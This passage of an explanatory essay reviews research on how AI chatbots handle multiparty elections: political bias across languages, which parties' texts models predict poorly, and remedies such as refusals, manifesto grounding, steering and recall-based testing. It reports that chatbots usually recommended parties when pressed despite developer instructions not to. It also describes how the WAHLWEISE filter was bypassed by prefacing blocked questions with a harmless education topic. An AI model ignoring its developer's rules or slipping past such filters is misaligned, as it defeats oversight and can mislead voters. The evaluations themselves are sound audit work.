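Researchers who can't change a model's training text can vary the language of the prompt instead, hoping that a Turkish question draws more on Turkish text. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave the Political Compass test to seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Aya families in 14 languages, with 11 versions of the instructions. Nearly all the models gave some of their most libertarian-left answers in English. Answers in Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian were more centrist or right-leaning, depending on the model.

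The 14 languages form 91 pairs. In the larger Aya model, 53 of those pairs differed significantly on the social axis, compared with only 16 in the smallest Qwen model.

If English prompts bring out American politics, the English answers must reflect American liberals, or the kind of people who write a lot online, because the average American voter is not on the libertarian left. The centrist answers may be due to poor comprehension. Llama 3.1 officially supports eight languages, and Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian are not among them. A model that only partly understands a proposition will answer more erratically, and erratic answers tend to average out near the middle of the map. Poor comprehension can't fully explain the pattern, though, because the smaller Aya model's answers in Turkish, a language it does support, were firmly in the authoritarian right.

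The bigger problem for measuring compression, though, is that a change in a model's political position doesn't show whether the number of parties it recognises has changed. A model could give more conservative answers in Turkish and still name every party in the Turkish parliament, or give identical answers in English and Dutch and leave out the CDA in both. A test of compression would give the same chatbot the same voter profiles in both languages, with web search off, and compare the effective number of parties it recommends in each.

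Models' answers differ much less between Western European languages. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, started with 15 models and kept the six that gave reasonably stable answers to statements from European voting aids. They found no significant overall difference between answers in English and those in German, French, Spanish or Italian, but they did find a few on individual issues. For example, the models supported environmental protection more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

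Similar answers across languages could mean that a model has one set of opinions for all of them, or separate sets that happen to agree. To find out which, Weeber and colleagues trained copies of two small models to prefer left-wing or right-wing answers, using only statements from English-language party manifestos. The answers shifted by almost the same amount in all five languages. Gurgurov and colleagues got a similar result by comparing the internal activity of a Llama model on liberal and conservative English texts, then adding the difference while the model was answering. This shifted its answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French too.

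Weeber and colleagues say they can't identify the cause of the transfer because they don't know enough about how the models were trained. The transfer still makes one part of the American-origin claim more believable. If post-training in English changes a model's answers in German and Italian, then guidelines about fairness between Democrats and Republicans could easily affect its answers to Dutch users in Dutch.

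It also weakens the most obvious test of the claim, which is to look for more compression in English than in the national language. A model that carries its political assumptions from one language to another would compress Dutch politics equally in both, even if all of those assumptions came from American text. Only a clear difference between the languages would therefore be informative.

### Which parties' texts are hard to predict

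None of this measures what a model has learned about particular parties. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, get closer by measuring how well models predict the words that parties themselves use. Their main measure is perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = 2^{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log_2 P(t_i \mid t_{<i})}$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $P(t_i \mid t_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigned to token $i$ given the tokens before it. Suppose a manifesto contains the phrase "lower taxes now", and the model assigned the three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The base-2 logarithms are −1, −2 and −3, which average −2, so the perplexity is 2 squared, or 4. This is the same uncertainty as choosing between four equally likely words each time. If the model assigned a probability of 1/8 to every word in another party's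 phrase, the perplexity would be 8.

Lerner and Yvon tested ten models on manifestos, national parliamentary debates and speeches from the European Parliament, covering 37 languages in all. The European speeches, from 2009 to 2011, allow the fairest comparison because every sentence exists in the same 21 languages. The table gives the results for two of the models before post-training. Numbers are comparable only within a column.

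| Group in the European Parliament | Llama 3.1 (70B) | Qwen3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Social democrats (S&D) | 17.7 | 14.2 |
| Christian democrats and conservatives (EPP) | 17.8 | 14.2 |
| Eurosceptics (EFD) | 17.9 | 14.6 |
| Radical left (NGL) | 19.7 | 16.0 |
| Liberals (ALDE) | 20.6 | 15.9 |
| Greens and regionalists (EFA) | 21.0 | 16.6 |
| National conservatives (ECR) | 21.6 | 16.9 |
| Members without a group | 21.7 | 17.2 |

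The two big traditional groups, one on the left and one on the right, were the easiest to predict, and the liberals and Greens were harder. Of the evidence on causes, this comes closest to a two-party pattern. National manifestos in ten languages gave a similar result, with social democrats predicted best, conservatives usually next and nationalist parties almost always last.

Size doesn't explain the whole pattern. The EFD, which included Nigel Farage's UKIP, was one of the smallest groups, but the models predicted its speeches almost as well as those of the two largest groups. In Portugal, the manifesto text of the far-right Chega was the hardest for all ten models to predict, as one might expect from the other results. But the text of PAN, a tiny animal-rights party, was the easiest or tied for easiest for every model.

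Social democrats and conservatives are also the closest European equivalents of Democrats and Republicans, so these results are consistent with the American-origin claim. They are also consistent with an explanation based on prominence, because parties from these two families have led most Western European governments since 1945, making their way of talking common in European text as well. The European Parliament results don't suggest that closeness to English-language politics helped much, because British parties were the largest in both the EFD and the ECR, and the models predicted one group well and the other badly.

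The study is more informative about which stage of training produces the pattern. Across the European Parliament groups, the Llama and Qwen models' perplexities before and after post-training correlated at 0.99. Lerner and Yvon conclude that the unevenness comes from pretraining and that post-training hardly changes it. The evidence is convincing for how well models predict party texts, and the unevenness matters in practice because groups with higher perplexity also tended to get worse machine translations. But post-training could still affect voting advice, because a chatbot can predict a party's speeches well and still avoid recommending that party.

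Perplexity is a poor guide to which parties chatbots recommend. Models predict nationalist parties' texts worst, yet chatbots recommended the nationalist PVV most often in the Netherlands. This makes more sense if recommendations depend on text about a party rather than the party's own texts. Newspapers have written about the PVV's leader, Geert Wilders, for twenty years, mostly in language unlike his own.

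### Democrats, Republicans and the BJP

If models learned politics from American text and applied it everywhere, their biases for or against American parties should extend to the left and right in other countries. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) partly tested this in *Beyond Western Politics*. They gave six models pairs of sentences that were identical except for the name of a party or leader from the United States or India, and asked which was more plausible. Some sentences were flattering, and others made accusations such as embezzlement or torture.

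In the American pairs, the models chose the Democrats for 600 of the positive statements and the Republicans for 48. They chose the Democrats for 43 of the negative statements and the Republicans for 580. They favored Democratic leaders over Republican ones to a similar degree.

The results for India were quite different. The BJP, a Hindu nationalist party, got both the most positive and the most negative associations. Atal Bihari Vajpayee, a BJP prime minister, came out favourably more than 70 per cent of the time, while two members of the Gandhi family, which has long led the rival Congress party, came out mostly unfavourably. A model that treated the BJP as India's Republicans and Congress as its Democrats should have done roughly the opposite. Prominence fits the BJP's results better. If a model tends to pick the party that appears most often in its training data, that party will get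 more of both the positive and the negative associations.

Kumar and colleagues instead suggest that the split is more extreme for the United States because Western material dominates the training data. That may be right, but they did not test it, and the design would produce some of the difference anyway. The test had only two American parties, so every comparison between parties was between a Democrat and a Republican, and even a slight preference gives a lopsided total if the model applies it consistently. India had at least three parties in the test, and a party that loses to a second can still win against a third.

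The experiment also can't show whether a model would leave out Indian parties, because every prompt named them. It is useful evidence against a simple transfer of American partisanship, but India is a special case because its large English-language press gives a model far more English text about the BJP than about the ChristenUnie.

### Models from outside the United States

Two of the six models that Kumar and colleagues tested came from Mistral, a French company, and they split the American parties as sharply as GPT-4o did. This is not surprising for questions about American parties, but it is an early sign that a developer's nationality may be a poor stand-in for the text its models were trained on.

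A more direct test would use a model built for one country. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* includes two, NorskGPT for Norway and Aguila-7B for Spain. Their responses to party names mostly didn't make political sense, although they should have if national text had given the models a better grasp of national parties. NorskGPT became more supportive of motions when the prompt attributed them to the Socialist Left, but less supportive when it attributed them to the Conservatives or to Red, a party further left. For most parties, naming the party changed Aguila's votes in both directions, which looks more like instability than a political view.

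These results count against the idea that adding some local text to a model's training will fix the problem. They are only weak evidence against the claim that the pattern has American origins, because both models are small and both started from existing models. Aguila is Falcon-7B, which was trained mainly on English web pages, with further training in Spanish, Catalan and English. NorskGPT also adapts a general model. Any American assumptions in the original models could have survived the further training.

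General-purpose models from other countries behave much like American ones. In the parliamentary votes, Chen and colleagues found the same general lean in Mistral, DeepSeek (China) and Falcon3 (United Arab Emirates). In the European Parliament speeches, Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, ranked the party groups almost exactly as Llama did. Kang's South Korean simulation likewise showed no advantage for the non-American models.

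So either American text has little to do with the pattern, or non-American developers train on much the same text as American ones. Good evidence supports the second explanation. When Nayeem and Rafiei asked encyclopaedic questions in English, models from China, France, Britain, Italy and the Emirates answered in American English 73 to 75 per cent of the time, within the American models' range of 69 to 79. StableLM 2, from a British company, splits the words they tested into exactly the same fragments as GPT-4.

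One study did find a difference by the developer's country. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) reports that models recommend American companies and products too often, and that DeepSeek does this less than its American rivals. The suggested cause is the amount of American commercial text in training. If so, training on different text can reduce an American default without removing it. But parties, unlike brands, don't compete across borders, so an American influence on a chatbot's advice to Dutch voters would have to work indirectly, through the way it groups Dutch parties.

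### The experiment that would settle it

The cleanest test would be to train the same model twice, once on an ordinary mixture of text and once on that mixture without the text about US politics, and then give both versions the same voter profiles. Suppose the profiles are spread evenly over fifteen Dutch parties, but the effective number of parties in the ordinary version's recommendations is 5. If the number is 10 for the version trained without US politics, the American-origin claim is largely right, but if it is also 5, the claim is wrong, at least for pretraining.

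Comparing two versions of a model, one trained with the American text and one without it, wouldn't quite be enough. The second version would need other text as a replacement, or it would be trained on less material. If the replacement is Dutch news, an improvement could come from having more Dutch text rather than less American text. To separate these explanations, a third version could keep the American text and use the same amount of Dutch news to replace, say, recipes and product reviews. If that version improved just as much, the problem would be a shortage of Dutch text, and the American text would be harmless.

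The post-training would need the same treatment, with American and non-American examples of political fairness. The profiles should also include voters who combine left-wing economics with traditional social views, to test whether the model treats economic and social views as a single axis.

No one has published this experiment. In the closest study, *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 35 models of 500 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch on English-language news. They trained some on news from only one continent, and eight on news from three of the four continents. Every model got the same amount of text, about 42 billion tokens.

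The models predicted news from the continent they were trained on better than news from elsewhere. Leaving a continent out of the training data made predictions worse for that continent, and labelling the remaining articles by country didn't fix this. A model trained on all four continents did a little worse on each than a model of the same size trained only on that continent. Because the total amount of text was fixed, the mixed models also had less local text, so the comparison can't show whether the foreign text itself made predictions worse.

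Mukherjee and colleagues studied a slightly different failure, in which a model can produce the local fact but defaults to the dominant one. Asked when the school year starts, a model may answer "September" because that is right for the United States, even though it can also give the answer for Australia. Something similar could happen with a question like "what do conservatives think about health care?", which doesn't name a country. This explanation is less likely for the Dutch voting advice, where the policy statements and the parties made the country obvious.

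The Dutch test wouldn't work as it stands for these models, because the European part of their training news comes from Britain and Ireland and so contains little about Dutch parties. The models are also very small. Even when the prompt named the country, the 3-billion-parameter models moved towards the right answer for both countries in only 21 to 24 per cent of the paired questions, and matching a voter to one of fifteen parties on thirty statements is much harder. Ireland would be a good place to start with larger models, because it has a multiparty system and an English-language press, which would remove the language problem.

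Researchers could separate out the American text, at least roughly. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* extracts state media articles from FineWeb by matching web addresses, and the same method could remove American news sites. It would miss the many articles about Washington in British and Dutch newspapers, so a classifier would have to find those. The main obstacle is computing power. Mukherjee and colleagues needed about five days on four graphics processors for each one-billion-parameter model, and a model able to give passable voting advice would take vastly more. A less demanding experiment could start from an open model such as OLMo 3, whose training text is public, and continue training several copies on different mixtures. That would show whether more American political text makes compression worse, but not whether a model that had never read any would still show compression.

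## Ways to correct it

Several remedies could work whether or not American training text causes the problem. A chatbot that declines to give voting advice can't recommend the PVV to CDA voters, and one that looks up the CDA's positions doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. Adding Dutch training text, however, would help only if a shortage of it is part of the problem.

### Declining to recommend a party

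Joost van der Burgt of the Dutch data protection authority told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that chatbots should refuse to give voting advice, just as they already refuse to help people build improvised weapons. Voters can check how a voting aid calculates its result, but they can't check how a chatbot arrives at its answer.

It is hard to make models reliably refuse to recommend a party or candidate. For the 2024 American election, OpenAI said it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates "even when asked explicitly". Atkinson and Saproza quote this statement, but the models they tried usually recommended a party when pressed. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) concluded in February 2026 that the companies' safeguards often didn't work. In April, the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reported that ChatGPT and Gemini still tended to favour certain parties when Danes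 asked whom to vote for. Refusals may be becoming more common, since assistants made no recommendation in 82 per cent of answers in Spain in November.

Some developers add a filter that checks each question before the model answers it. WAHLWEISE, a German election chatbot, had a filter that stopped users from asking where any party stood on the legality of abortion, a question taken straight from the Wahl-O-Mat. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* also tested 54 sensitive terms, mostly to do with extremism. The filter blocked 43 of them, but let all 43 through when the question began with something harmless about education. In response to one of these reworded questions, WAHLWEISE named the liberal FDP as the party closest to a banned far-right group.

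Refusing every request for advice doesn't change how a model answers other questions. Someone who asks what the parties would do about rents may still get an answer that mentions only two of them, as often happened with Copilot and Perplexity in Spain.

Refusing also has a cost, which Atkinson and Saproza's German data make it possible to estimate. They scored the match between a voter and party $j$ as

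$$C_j = -\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,|x_i - z_{ij}|$$

where $x_i$ is the voter's position on issue $i$, $z_{ij}$ is the party's, both from 1 to 11, and $w_i$ is the issue's importance to the voter, from 1 to 5. A voter at 9 on immigration who gives it an importance of 5 loses 15 points with a party at 6. A perfect match scores zero.

Just over half the voters would have had a better match if they had followed Gemini's advice instead of voting as they did. About 12 per cent would have had a worse match, and nothing would have changed for the rest. The average gain was 7.84, equivalent to moving about a point and a half closer to one's party on a very important issue. The gain was 43 per cent larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32 per cent larger for the least educated than for the most educated.

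These gains cover three issues, and people also vote for other reasons. Still, the gains suggest that a bare refusal most harms the people who know least. They are also the least likely to look for a voting aid themselves, so a refusal should at least link to one.

### Grounding answers in party documents

Wahl.Chat, the German election chatbot built by Michel Schimpf and his team, searches the parties' manifestos for passages relevant to a user's question. It then gives those passages to an OpenAI model, which writes an answer with links to the sources. If a manifesto doesn't cover the subject, the chatbot is supposed to tell the user. Users can also have it check a party's claims against the web.

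*A Cautionary Tale* compared Wahl.Chat's answers with five parties' official answers to the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements, using two wordings of each question, for a total of 380 chatbot answers. A quarter differed from the party's own answer, including 21 that were the opposite. Most of the other discrepancies involved a neutral answer from either the chatbot or the party. These are less worrying because a manifesto may not cover every subject in the Wahl-O-Mat.

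Some of the 21 concerned heating. The CDU and the FDP had both agreed that new heating systems should still be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels, but Wahl.Chat gave the opposite answer for each. In the FDP's case, Wahl.Chat found that the party favoured climate-friendly technology and inferred that the party would disagree. So a model can retrieve a genuine passage and still draw the wrong conclusion about something the passage doesn't cover.

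WAHLWEISE, which also searched manifestos but used a Llama model, matched the official answers only 46 per cent of the time. One of its answers was that the SPD did not support further military aid to Ukraine, although the party's manifesto explicitly supported it. Searching documents therefore does not guarantee accuracy, which depends heavily on whether the search finds the right passage.

These tests date from February 2025, and current models would probably do better. A bigger problem is that the researchers checked the SPD, Greens, FDP, CDU and AfD but not Die Linke or the BSW, the two parties that Gemini hardly ever recommended. So the tests can't show whether grounding helps the parties that most need it.

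It is safer to extract the parties' positions before the election and have people check them. Gudiño-Rosero gave a model each party's manifesto and a list of policy questions, and the model could answer that the party agrees, that it disagrees, or that its position is unknown. He repeated this with manifesto excerpts of different lengths and read the text himself in the rare cases where the answers varied. An ordinary program can then compare a voter's views with every party's positions in the resulting table, so the chatbot only has to explain the result. But a small party with a short manifesto will have more unknowns, and somebody has to decide how to score them. StemWijzer and the Wahl-O-Mat avoid this problem by asking the parties directly.

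A chatbot from researchers at Tilburg University explains the statements in a voting aid without using generative AI. A user clicks a button or types a question, software matches it to one of the expected questions, and the chatbot returns an answer that a researcher wrote beforehand. In experiments reported in *Enhancing Voting Advice Applications* (van Veggel, Kamoen and Liebrecht, 2026), people who used a voting aid with the chatbot scored higher on political knowledge than those who had a voting aid without extra information. But writing the answers takes a lot of time, and the chatbot can't handle a question that nobody anticipated.

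The researchers also interviewed politicians from 18 local parties, along with two council registrars. Most supported adding explanations, party positions and summaries of the arguments for and against each proposal. But summaries can leave out less common arguments. An earlier Tilburg chatbot used the two or three most common arguments on each side, without naming parties. On arms for Ukraine, that method could easily omit Die Linke's case for combining sanctions with diplomacy, because only one party makes it. Naming the party behind each argument would take more room but would keep such positions visible.

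### Longer lists, more questions and a briefing on the parties

The easiest remedy is to have the chatbot list every party. This guarantees that the CDA appears, but a list of fifteen names doesn't help anyone choose, and the model can still describe all but two of them badly. Asking for more names also doesn't ensure a fair ranking. The AP asked for three parties each time, and the chatbots still almost never recommended centrist parties.

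Naming the parties in the prompt is not enough either. The Japanese prompt listed all eleven, and the models still assigned most left-leaning voters to the Communists on several issues. Kang's South Korean prompt worked much better once it described the centrist candidate's pledges in detail. A useful briefing should therefore include the parties' positions as well as their names and, for questions about government, which parties have ruled out governing together. For the Dutch test, this would mean a table of about 450 positions, which fits easily into a current model's prompt. Rerunning the test with and without the table would be inexpensive and would show how much of the problem comes from missing information.

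Someone has to keep the briefing current, because parties split and merge, sometimes weeks before an election. Whoever writes it also decides which issues matter. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research on Smartvote, a Swiss voting aid, in which seemingly small choices about questions, weights and how to measure similarity substantially changed the recommendations.

Clarifying questions help when a voter has said too little. If the voter wants stricter asylum rules, a question about development aid would help separate the CDA from the PVV. The best next question is usually the one that divides the remaining parties most evenly. Each question makes the advice more accurate but also raises the chance that the voter gives up.

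*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (Zhu, Kempermann and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot of this kind with 331 Germans before the 2024 European election. The chatbot first invited open questions. It then had users choose parties and topics, asked for their views on ten policy statements and ranked the chosen parties. Less educated participants were more likely to feel informed, which fits the German evidence on who gains most from advice. But the survey did not measure whether participants were correctly informed, and the chatbot had no manifestos to consult.

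The tool's ranking covered only the parties the user had selected, so someone who had never heard of Volt would probably not have seen it there, however good a match it was. A better design would compare the user with every party and let them remove parties afterwards.

### Changing the model

Another option is to steer a model, which means changing its internal activity while it answers, as Gurgurov and colleagues did with a small Llama model. They compared its responses to 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts in each of its attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words affect the next one. In the most informative head, a simple classifier could tell the two kinds of text apart 90 per cent of the time. For each head, they calculated a direction from one group to the other:

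$$v = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_0 \rVert}$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the head's average activity for the two groups. The researchers then added a multiple of $v$ to the output of the 256 most informative heads, a quarter of the total. This moved the model's Political Compass position in the intended direction for all eleven English versions of the prompt.

In other languages, steering often damaged the answers. The table gives the average number of unusable answers to the 62 propositions at a medium steering strength.

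| Language | Before steering | Steered conservative | Steered liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

When the researchers steered the model in a liberal direction in Turkish, more than half its answers were unusable, so its new position is based only on the remaining answers.

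Nadeem and colleagues tried to make steering more consistent across languages. Before steering, they rotated each language's internal representations to line up with the English ones, so that a single direction would work for all of them. They also applied a stronger correction when the model's confidence was higher. With this method, most languages ended up close to the middle of the Compass and closer to one another, and writing quality fell only slightly on automated measures.

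They acknowledge that using English as the reference may carry English-language assumptions into the other languages. That makes English a questionable starting point for correcting models suspected of applying American assumptions to Dutch politics.

Steering a model along a left-right line can't bring back the parties it leaves out. Suppose a chatbot recommends GroenLinks-PvdA to 70 per cent of voters and the PVV to 30 per cent, which gives an effective number of parties of 1.7. Steering it to the right might produce an even split, which would be perfectly balanced but raise the effective number only to 2. The chatbot would still recommend one of the same two parties to voters who belong with the CDA, because a push to the left or right gives the model no information about what the CDA wants.

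Training on national text could supply that information, but the Norwegian, Spanish and Korean models showed little benefit from it, perhaps because they were small or were trained on too much English text. For facts about parties, a document that developers can update is also more practical than retraining, since a model trained in 2024 would have learned that the CDA had five seats, which is now outdated.

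Local raters could help correct the model's standard for a good answer, which documents don't fix. A Dutch rater is more likely than an American one to notice that a "balanced" summary has skipped the Christian democrats. Nobody seems to have tested whether using local raters reduces compression. A panel of 50 raters that mirrored the 2025 election would include about one SGP voter, whom the others would outvote. It would be better to recruit several supporters of each party and ask them whether the model describes their own party fairly.

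### Measuring which parties disappear

Developers can't tell whether any of these remedies works if they test only two sides. The measurements they need are simple once each voter profile in a test has a known best party. For example, developers could invent a country with five parties and write 20 profiles of voters who best match each one. The table shows which party a chatbot recommends to these voters.

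| Best match | Labour | Greens | Centre | Liberals | Nationalists | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour (20) | 18 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| Greens (20) | 13 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30% |
| Centre (20) | 8 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 10% |
| Liberals (20) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 11 | 35% |
| Nationalists (20) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 19 | 95% |
| **Total recommended** | **40** | **7** | **3** | **13** | **37** | |

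A test that compares only left and right would show little wrong here, because the two parties on the left get 47 recommendations and the two on the right get 50. The voters who belong with the Centre are also split almost evenly, with 8 sent to the left and 10 to the right.

The problem shows up in *recall*, the share of a party's profiles that the chatbot matches to that party. Recall is 90 per cent or more for Labour and the Nationalists but only 10 per cent for the Centre. The rows of the table, called a confusion table, show where the chatbot placed the other profiles. It matched most of the Greens' profiles to Labour, the neighbouring party, and split the Centre's between parties on both sides.

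The effective number of parties summarises the loss. For the profiles it is 5, and for the recommendations it is

$$N = \frac{1}{0.40^2 + 0.07^2 + 0.03^2 + 0.13^2 + 0.37^2} = 3.1$$

Testers should report this score alongside recall, because a chatbot that picked parties at random would get close to 5 while naming the wrong party for four voters in five.

Some errors are worse than others, so it also helps to measure how much worse the recommended party fits than the best one. Atkinson and Saproza measured this gap with their match score. For Gemini, the average gap was largest among people who had voted for Die Linke or the BSW and almost zero among AfD voters. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, though, neither Die Linke nor BSW voters differed significantly from CDU/CSU voters.

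The AP already has the data for all these measures from its Dutch test. Publishing a full confusion table for each chatbot would let outsiders see whether a new version had improved, and for which parties.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on "high-risk" systems, which companies may sell in the EU only after a risk assessment. These include systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Tools that voters never deal with directly, such as software for organising a campaign, are excluded. The European Commission's *Recital 62* explains that the aim is to protect the right to vote from outside interference and to protect democracy more generally.

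Whether this covers ChatGPT depends on the word "intended". OpenAI doesn't market ChatGPT as a way to influence votes, but many people use it for advice that could affect how they vote. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, address such cases. As the law firm Hogan Lovells reads the draft, a general-purpose chatbot could count as high-risk if its documentation doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses.

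According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has no formal timetable for adopting the guidelines, and they won't be binding even once adopted. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The EU has also postponed the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, so they won't yet apply when France elects a new president.

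If the final guidelines keep this approach, companies will have a good reason to rule out voting advice in their documentation but little reason to describe the parties better. A chatbot whose documentation rules out voting advice could explain Dutch politics in terms of just the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA and still avoid the high-risk rules. A specialised tool that compares all fifteen parties might be subject to them, because its purpose is to help people decide how to vote.

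The companies' own rules leave the same gap. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, calls for giving different views attention in proportion to their acceptance and the evidence for them. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude calls for balanced information on contested questions. Both instructions also apply outside the United States, but neither specifies how many parties a balanced answer should include. OpenAI's promise not to recommend candidates was written for an American election, whereas Dutch or German users usually ask about parties.

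### Dividing the space

Suppose a chatbot has 300 words to describe what the Dutch parties would do about housing. If it divides them equally, each of the fifteen parties gets 20 words. If it divides them in proportion to seats, D66 and the PVV get 52 each, the SGP gets 6, and Volt gets 2.

Giving every party equal space is the easiest rule to defend before an election, when all parties are asking for votes on the same terms. Voting aids already treat parties equally in their scoring. But 20 words per party leaves little room for more than a slogan, and the rule still needs a cut-off, since 27 lists stood in 2025. Limiting the answer to parties with seats would exclude every newcomer.

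Dividing an answer's space among parties by vote share reflects what the public chose and how much power each party is likely to have, so it suits questions about what parliament will do next. But during a campaign it favours the winners of the previous election. In October 2025 it would have given the CDA a thirtieth of the answer, days before the party won 18 seats. Polls are more current, but using them would reward parties for being ahead.

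Germany's Parties Act offers a compromise. It lets public bodies that provide services to parties, such as broadcasting time, give larger parties more, but a party with a full parliamentary group must get at least half as much as any other party. A chatbot could adopt a similar minimum.

For someone choosing a party, the most helpful rule is to cover the parties relevant to that person. A voter who wants a larger welfare state and a more traditional society has little use for a paragraph on the VVD. But the chatbot must first work out which parties are relevant, and chatbots did this badly in the Dutch test. Selecting by relevance could therefore hide the CDA from voters who agree with it.

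Which parties an answer covers, and at what length, should depend on the question. If a user asks what the parties want, it is fairest to give each party a short entry of equal length, even if the answer runs well past 300 words. If the user asks who could govern, seats matter most. If the user asks which party suits them, the parties should be ranked by relevance, provided that the ranking comes from a published table of positions and the user can open the full list.
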